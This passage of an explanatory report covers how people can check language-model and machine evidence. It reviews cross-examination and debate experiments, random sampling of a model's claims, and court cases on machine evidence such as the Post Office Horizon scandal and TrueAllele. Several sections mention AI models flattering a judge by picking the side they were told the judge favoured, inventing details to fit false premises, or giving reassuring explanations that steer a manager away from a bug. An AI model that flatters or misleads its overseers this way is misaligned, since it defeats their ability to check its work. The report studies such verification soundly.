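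Later work has focused on asking better questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that extracts statements from a model's explanation and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with a predicted answer. In one case, a Jewish guest donates items at a charity dinner and a Sikh guest hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, a model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items but then named the Sikh guest. The system then asked whether donating items implies giving them, and a yes would contradict the model's original answer.

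Human raters gave top marks to 45% of the questions (18 of 40) from the best version of this system and 38% (23 of 60) from the best version that used a language model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system failed to produce a usable result more often, but the questions it did produce were rated higher. Villa and colleagues rated whether a question could reveal a contradiction, but did not measure whether seeing the contradictions would help someone make better decisions.

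*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has questioners choose each attack from a list and declare which one they are using. They can, for example, dispute the evidence or press an opponent on something it has admitted it does not know. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has a verifier model challenge the weakest part of another model's reasoning before accepting or rejecting the answer. In the strictest version, the verifier is told to challenge by default, on the assumption that almost every answer to a very hard question has a part worth probing.

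Zhang and colleagues tested this procedure on difficult science questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Answers that survived questioning unchanged were more accurate than the rest with some pairs of models, but not with others. The verifier did better when the researchers told the other model to defend wrong answers, rejecting most of them. A model may be easier to catch when it defends an answer it would not have given than when it defends its own mistaken answer.

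### Questions from the person who decides

The manager could also question the model directly, but experiments on debate give little reason to expect this to help much. Khan and colleagues' judges did no better when they could question the debaters, probably because the debaters had already raised most of the points a judge would have asked about.

A judge's questions should matter more when there is only one consultant, because nobody else will raise what the consultant leaves out. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, judges could question the consultant, but those with mainstream views still became less accurate. The consultant always spoke last, presenting its final evidence after it had made its case and answered the judge's questions. The questions may have prevented some errors, but the study did not compare this consultant with one whom judges could not question.

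Zhang and colleagues worked out when a person questioning one model can justifiably accept its claim. In their example, a conference organiser has a schedule produced by a model, along with the model's claim that it contains no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. The organiser then checks randomly chosen items from the list by asking the model for the relevant entries and comparing them with the original records. If one speaker has a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the comparison reveals the conflict regardless of the model's claim.

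A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does so. The chance of a false claim passing is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser multiplies these figures over successive checks and accepts the claim once the product falls to a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the claim. The limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

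The manager could use this method without reading any code. Suppose the program calculates pay for 1,000 people, and the manager compares the results for randomly chosen employees with their contracts. If a bug affects 100 people, each check has a 10% chance of exposing it, and the probability that 29 checks would all miss it is below 5%. But if the bug affects only one person, getting that probability below 5% takes 2,995 random checks, so it would be quicker to check all 1,000 employees once.

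The manager's mistakes add to the difficulty, because every extra check is another chance to misread a figure and reject a perfect program. Rechecking each mismatch would avoid most of these false alarms.

Free questioning has a smaller role in this scheme than in a courtroom. The manager may ask the model to explain a strange figure, and the reply may suggest where to look next, but it doesn't count as evidence. A model could give reassuring explanations that steer the manager away from the bug. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the manager follow hunches only if a fixed share of the checks remains random. If half the checks are random, the guaranteed chance of finding the bug falls from 10% to 5% per check, and the manager needs 59 checks instead of 29.

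For some tasks a well-designed question is much more powerful. Freivalds' check, a standard test in computer science, multiplies a random list of zeros and ones by the matrices in a claimed matrix product, which is far less work than repeating the multiplication. It exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five passes leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing an error. Most claims a manager has to judge have no such test. The soundness of a long legal argument, for instance, does not depend on a list of items that someone could sample.

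### What copies can and cannot reveal

Questioning changes a human witness. Lebensfeld and Smalarz cite two experiments in which students became more confident in their answers after repeated questioning, although the answers were no more accurate. A model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier questioning. A questioner can therefore ask a thousand copies the same question, change one word and ask a thousand more, and attribute any consistent difference to that word. Cohen and colleagues made little use of this, because their examiner questioned the model in one continuing conversation, where the model could see its previous answers and keep its new ones consistent with them.

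Repeating a question exposes mistakes that vary between answers, but it is much less useful when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested ways of detecting errors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made on questions about pairs of scientists. The model often knew the fact about each scientist separately but got the combined question wrong. The table gives the probability that each method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

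| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Semantic Entropy: how much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT: how well repeated answers support one another | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA: a classifier that reads the model's activations | 0.66 |
| MiniCheck: comparison with the scientists' full profiles | 0.81 |

Comparing the model's answers with one another was hardly better than guessing. Reading its activations helped somewhat, and checking its answers against an independent source worked best. In the conference schedule example, too, the organiser's evidence came from the records rather than the model's replies.

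Like people, models may also be swayed by leading questions. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes an examiner that questions models about images. It asks some questions to get the model to confirm what it has already said. Others include a premise that the image does not support, to test whether the model rejects the premise or invents details to fit it. The researchers built the examiner because tests that use isolated questions often miss these failures. The debate experiments provide related evidence, since models that could choose a side often chose the one they had been told the judge favoured.

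However, when Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether it was sure, it retracted about one in five of its wrong answers in the search-engine collection and only about one in fourteen of its right ones. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones much better than the five- and six-year-olds did, but the question was neutral. An insistent user who proposes a particular wrong answer puts more pressure on a model, and its response probably depends on how its developer trained it.

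Copies make it possible to measure this weakness in a way that no court could with a human witness. The manager could ask one copy of the model to confirm that the program starts paying overtime after 40 hours a week, and ask a second copy to confirm that it starts after 45. If each copy confirmed the number it was given, the manager would know that their answers were not evidence for either number. If both answered 40, the manager would know only that the model was consistent, and could check whether it was right by running a 42-hour week through the program.

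## Confronting machine evidence in court

Courts often have to act on machine output that nobody in the courtroom can check. A breath-testing device reports that a driver was over the limit, or an accounting system reports that money is missing. Unlike METR, a defendant can ask a judge to order access to the system. The findings of opponents who got access are some of the best evidence about contesting systems in actual use.

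### The right to confront a witness

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against him". The law professor Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), explains that this right was meant partly to prevent the old English practice of convicting people on written statements. A justice of the peace questioned the witness in private, and the prosecution read the result at trial. The statement might contain mistakes or omissions, but the defendant had nobody to question about them.

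The modern rule comes from *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), in which prosecutors played a wife's recorded police statement at her husband's trial, where she did not testify. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors can use a "testimonial" statement by an absent witness only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose is to establish facts for a prosecution. Earlier law had let judges admit such statements if they seemed reliable. The court rejected that approach because the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination rather than by a judge's impression.

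*Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) applied the rule to forensic laboratories. Prosecutors had used analysts' sworn certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and the analysts did not appear at trial. The court held, five to four, that the analysts were witnesses and had to testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst had left the laboratory, and a substitute gave his own opinion based on her notes. The court held that this offered her statements for their truth, because his opinion was worthless if they were false. It did not decide whether her notes were testimonial.

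If the absent analyst is a program, this protection mostly disappears, because courts have generally held that only people can be witnesses. The California Supreme Court took this view in 2012 in a case about blood-alcohol readings. Justice Goodwin Liu dissented, fearing that courts would "gradually recreate through machines instead of magistrates" the practice that the Sixth Amendment was meant to end. The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, offers little more help. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a pin on a Google Earth map, used to show that an arrest took place north of the Mexican border, was not hearsay because the software had placed it. The judges accepted that the pin would have been hearsay if a person had placed it.

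The traditional safeguards would fit machine evidence poorly anyway. A program can't take an oath, and it has no demeanor for a jury to judge. Prosecutors can call a human expert to present the output, but the expert may know little about how the program produced it. Roth warns that this creates "a veneer of scrutiny" while leaving the source of the claim unexamined.

The definition of "testimonial" is another obstacle. Companies keep most of their records to run their businesses, and such records usually aren't testimonial even when people write them. So an accounting system's output might be exempt from confrontation even if courts accepted that a machine could be a witness.

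### Roth's alternative

Roth argues that the law should give opponents a meaningful way to test a machine's credibility instead of trying to reproduce the oath and the witness stand. Machine output isn't distorted by forgetting or grudges, but it can be false because of a programmer's choices, ambiguous, or based on a faulty analysis of the facts. She wants jurors to have enough context to judge machine evidence, and she doesn't want courts to exclude it as a class, since it is often better than the human testimony it replaces.

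Most of that context would come from access before trial. The opponent could run the machine with different inputs and assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Where necessary, the opponent could also read the source code. Just as US prosecutors must hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses, they might have to disclose a machine's earlier results. If they ran a DNA program five times under different assumptions, the defence would see all five results, including any that favoured the defendant.

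In a New York State murder case, police had a tiny mixed DNA sample and a suspect, Nicholas Hillary. They sent the data to the creator of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly such a sample points to a particular person. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the data analysed with a rival program, STRmix, which calculated that the DNA data were about 300,000 times more probable if Hillary had contributed to the sample than if a random person had. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that produced the data had not completed the required checks, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016.

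Both programs had passed the usual tests for admission in many courts. Those tests rely heavily on validation studies, which have a particular weakness here. An examiner can test a breath machine on a sample with a known amount of alcohol. DNA programs instead report a likelihood ratio:

probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person did

Researchers can measure how often a program wrongly links people to a DNA sample, but the correct likelihood ratio for a crime scene sample is unknown. Roth suggests that courts could require a second program's result to agree with the first before relying on it. In Hillary's case, that requirement would have ended the prosecution before trial.

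Companies object to disclosing their source code, arguing that it is a trade secret and that a defendant who knows the published method doesn't need the code. The second argument is weak, because a program can implement a sound method badly. For example, a payroll program's specification might correctly set overtime to start after 40 hours, while its code starts it after 45. Secrecy is a more serious concern, but a court can let an expert read the code under an order not to reveal it.

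The cost of reviewing code is harder to deal with. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. A reviewer who managed 100 lines an hour would need 1,700 hours, most of a working year, for one program in one case. Welton (2024) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that confronting machines is practical if the method suits the type of machine, and offers guidance to "cash-strapped attorneys". Roth accepts that access to code does not guarantee proper examination. She thinks access might not be critical if opponents could experiment with the program freely and its developers had followed strict testing standards. Standards also spread the cost across cases, because one thorough review can serve every later case.

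### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of its branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls that Horizon showed. Many paid the difference from their savings. Others were prosecuted for theft or false accounting, often by the Post Office itself, which could bring its own criminal cases.

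Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to an older presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary" (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). A sub-postmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but Fujitsu held the fault records.

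Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records. Her expert could suggest ways the system might have failed but could not show that it had. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. By then, people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of a bug that had corrupted the accounts of dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. The bug affected a newer version of Horizon than the one in use when Misra's shortfall arose, so it might not have explained the missing money, but knowing about it would have helped her challenge the claim that Horizon was reliable. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

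More than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted in cases involving Horizon between 1999 and 2015. The presumption was especially dangerous here because the Post Office investigated branches where Horizon had reported something unusual. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, for a total of 120,000 a year. Theft causes a shortfall in 60 of those accounts, and a bug creates a false shortfall in another 60. Horizon's figures are correct for 99.95% of the accounts, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A court that presumes every reported shortfall is real because the system is usually right will be wrong about half of them.

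The full records came under scrutiny only when 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office together. The trial about Horizon began in March 2019. Each side's expert could study Fujitsu's log of known errors and its reports on individual incidents. The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing the error log and played down its importance.

On 16 December 2019, in the High Court case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The two experts had agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs with lasting effects on accounts. Fraser called the original version of Horizon, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He considered its successor somewhat better but still flawed, and the version introduced in 2017 much better. He also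 found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

One of the bugs could easily make an honest person appear to owe money. In 2015 a clerk serving Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen failed to close, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the same delivery four times, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than a hundred similar incidents going back five years. Computer Weekly made the bug public in 2015, and the claimants later used it as evidence that errors could cause losses.

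The Post Office's expert argued from averages that bugs could account for only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because it rested on unreliable assumptions. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was robust, despite what the records showed, to maintaining that the earth is flat.

More than access had changed since Misra's trial. The claimants could pool their evidence, and an outside investor paid for a case that cost tens of millions of pounds. Journalists and independent investigators had spent years collecting examples, and former Fujitsu employees testified about how the company handled faults. The court also considered whether Horizon could produce false shortfalls at all, rather than whether one defendant had stolen money. The claimants' own barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence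 in Post Office litigation*, emphasise the importance of careful evidence from experts and other witnesses.

A single defendant probably could not have made full use of the records without some of this help. But Misra also had an expert, who could do little more than suggest possibilities because he did not have the records. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

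### What opponents found in source code

The Horizon experts relied mainly on records of faults that Fujitsu had noticed. In several American cases, opponents have instead looked for unknown faults in the code.

In New Jersey, drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine. The state's Supreme Court had the manufacturer, Draeger, disclose the source code for independent review. One expert reported 19,500 errors and concluded that the code would not meet industry standards. He thought nine of them could affect a reading, but could not say with reasonable certainty that any had produced a false one. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the court accepted the machine's results subject to conditions and ordered changes to the software. One fault could affect the result when a driver had to give a third breath sample.

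The review therefore improved the machine without discrediting most of its past results. It also shows that the number of errors in a program is a poor guide to how often the program is wrong. Many of the 19,500 errors were departures from good programming practice, so the manager would need to know which ones could change somebody's pay.

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) came closer to changing an outcome. New York City's medical examiner had developed the program to interpret mixed DNA samples. In 2016 a federal judge gave the defence access to its code, and Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer, found that it sometimes discarded part of the DNA data before calculating a result. The published description of the method had not mentioned this step. The medical examiner's laboratory said the step made little difference, but prosecutors dropped the FST evidence from the case. In 2017 the judge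 lifted the secrecy order, making the code public.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes the review of FST's code as proof that the program was unreliable and "had to be eliminated". This overstates the review's effect, since the laboratory had already replaced FST with STRmix at the start of 2017. The review did reveal a choice that affected evidence against defendants and that neither they nor the courts had known about.

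Corey Pickett was accused of taking part in a shooting in Jersey City in 2017 that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he took as he fled. Ordinary DNA analysis had identified him as the main contributor to two samples from the mask, but the samples from the revolver were unsuitable for that method. Prosecutors had the revolver samples analysed with TrueAllele, which linked him to the gun. The defence asked for the source code so that it could challenge the program at a hearing on whether the science was generally accepted, but the trial judge refused.

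The appeal judges reversed that decision in February 2021. They held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code of a novel DNA program, together with its test results, bug reports and records of changes, under an order that protects the company's secrets. Trial judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else relevant. The defence met this standard with help from Adams, who had also reviewed the code of FST and STRmix.

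According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, TrueAllele had been through at least 30 validation studies, but none of the researchers had used the source code. The program's co-founder had taken part in six of the studies. Eighteen other courts had refused to order access to the code. The appeal judges gave Pickett the right to look for errors, but they did not establish that there were any or decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

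Their account of other programs is also open to dispute. They wrote that analysts found misleading errors in STRmix after its developers had to reveal the code. STRmix (2021) replied two weeks later that the comments about its program were incorrect. Defenders of these DNA programs argue that people found the errors by testing the software, and that reading unfamiliar code without knowing what to look for is a poor way to find faults. The New Jersey breath-test review is a counterexample, though it concerned a different kind of program.

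The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal to disclose TrueAllele's source code because independent testing had already taken place. According to the National Law Review, the evidence included 42 validation studies, eight of them peer reviewed, and a false-positive rate of 0.005%, compared with 2% to 6% for human analysts. Five unrelated programs had also produced similar results from the same evidence.

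Agreement among five programs is good evidence about that particular result, and better evidence than a general error rate. But testing can miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions. If a bug affects one sample in 10,000, a study of 1,000 typical samples has about a 90% chance of missing it. A reviewer who reads the code might notice the unusual condition and test it deliberately. The two methods work best together, so it matters that the New Jersey judges ordered the company to disclose its bug reports and test records as well as its code.

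### A risk score that stayed secret

Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. He pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a car used in a shooting. At his sentencing, the judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated him a high risk, and he received six years in prison. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed the answers to its questionnaire, so Loomis could check the facts it had used about him but not how it calculated his score from them.

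The right to confront witnesses generally does not apply at sentencing, so Loomis argued that the secrecy of the score's method denied him due process, the broader right to a fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It held that judges may consider such a score if it does not determine the sentence and if they receive written warnings about its limits, including that the company keeps its method secret. The court also noted that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score.

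Warning a judge that a method is secret gives the judge a reason to distrust all its scores equally, but does not help the judge recognise which scores are wrong. Similarly, the eyewitnesses' admissions about feedback did not help their listeners recognise mistaken testimony.

Outsiders learned something about COMPAS without its code. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county with their later criminal records. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Comparing scores with later records allowed people to argue about the program's errors, but it could not establish why the program had rated Loomis as it did.

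### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Faults in Horizon, the Alcotest and FST came to light, or became possible to prove, because an opponent gained access. These cases show that such access can be useful, but not how often it would expose an error that matters.

The well-known cases are a biased sample. Lawyers are more likely to fight for access when they suspect a fault, and a review that finds a serious error attracts more attention than one that finds nothing. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* mentions that TrueAllele's developer had previously let defence experts review its code. If those experts found nothing wrong, that should count as evidence too.

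There is also a bias in the other direction. When a court refuses access, as 18 courts did with TrueAllele before Pickett's appeal, any errors stay hidden and the case appears to support the machine. Many defendants plead guilty without testing the evidence. A better estimate would come from opening a random sample of the systems courts rely on and publishing every result, including reviews that found no errors.

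Finding an error also doesn't always change the verdict. Horizon's records helped overturn convictions, but most of the Alcotest's readings remained usable. The manager should therefore ask for records of past faults and a chance to test the payroll program, but shouldn't treat a list of coding errors as proof that the wages are wrong.

Source code will be less useful when the evidence comes from a language model. Programmers wrote the rules that FST followed, so a reader could find the step that discarded data. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and auditors who have the weights still struggle to interpret them. Roth recognises in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that greater transparency has limits for deep neural networks. The other kinds of access work better for language models. An opponent can run the model on new inputs, ask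 for results the other side chose not to use, and study the model's record on earlier cases.

### Rules under review

US federal judges have spent three years considering whether they need a new rule for AI evidence. Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI but does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. For example, a police officer might present a match from a facial recognition program without knowing how the program works.

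A judicial advisory committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft, open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought that term too broad. Some thought the problem had not yet arisen, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it was already occurring in criminal cases. Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to present AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied in a comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this".

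The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it. The new version, described in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), covers only artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would strengthen the judge's control over what the jury hears, but it does not give the opponent a right to examine the system. An opponent who wanted code, test access or error records would still have to seek them under other rules.

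The committee also reasoned that the hearsay rule is a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is true of a breath-testing machine, but a language model can answer a lawyer's questions. Roth suggested in 2017 that courts might one day question machines that can respond. Such questioning could clear up an ambiguity or expose a contradiction, but the experiments on language models suggest that it would miss errors the model makes consistently.

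Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the advisory committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June 2026. The committee planned an October symposium and was reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

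Britain's review addresses the Horizon problem more directly. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on whether courts should keep presuming that computers work correctly. Probable Futures, a research project, proposed shifting the burden of proof to prosecutors and software developers, because the sub-postmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. Horizon did both, since it recorded what clerks entered and calculated what the branch should hold. If a reform treated its accounts as mere records, a sub-postmaster prosecuted on them would be in the same position as Misra. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its conclusions, and the presumption remains in force.
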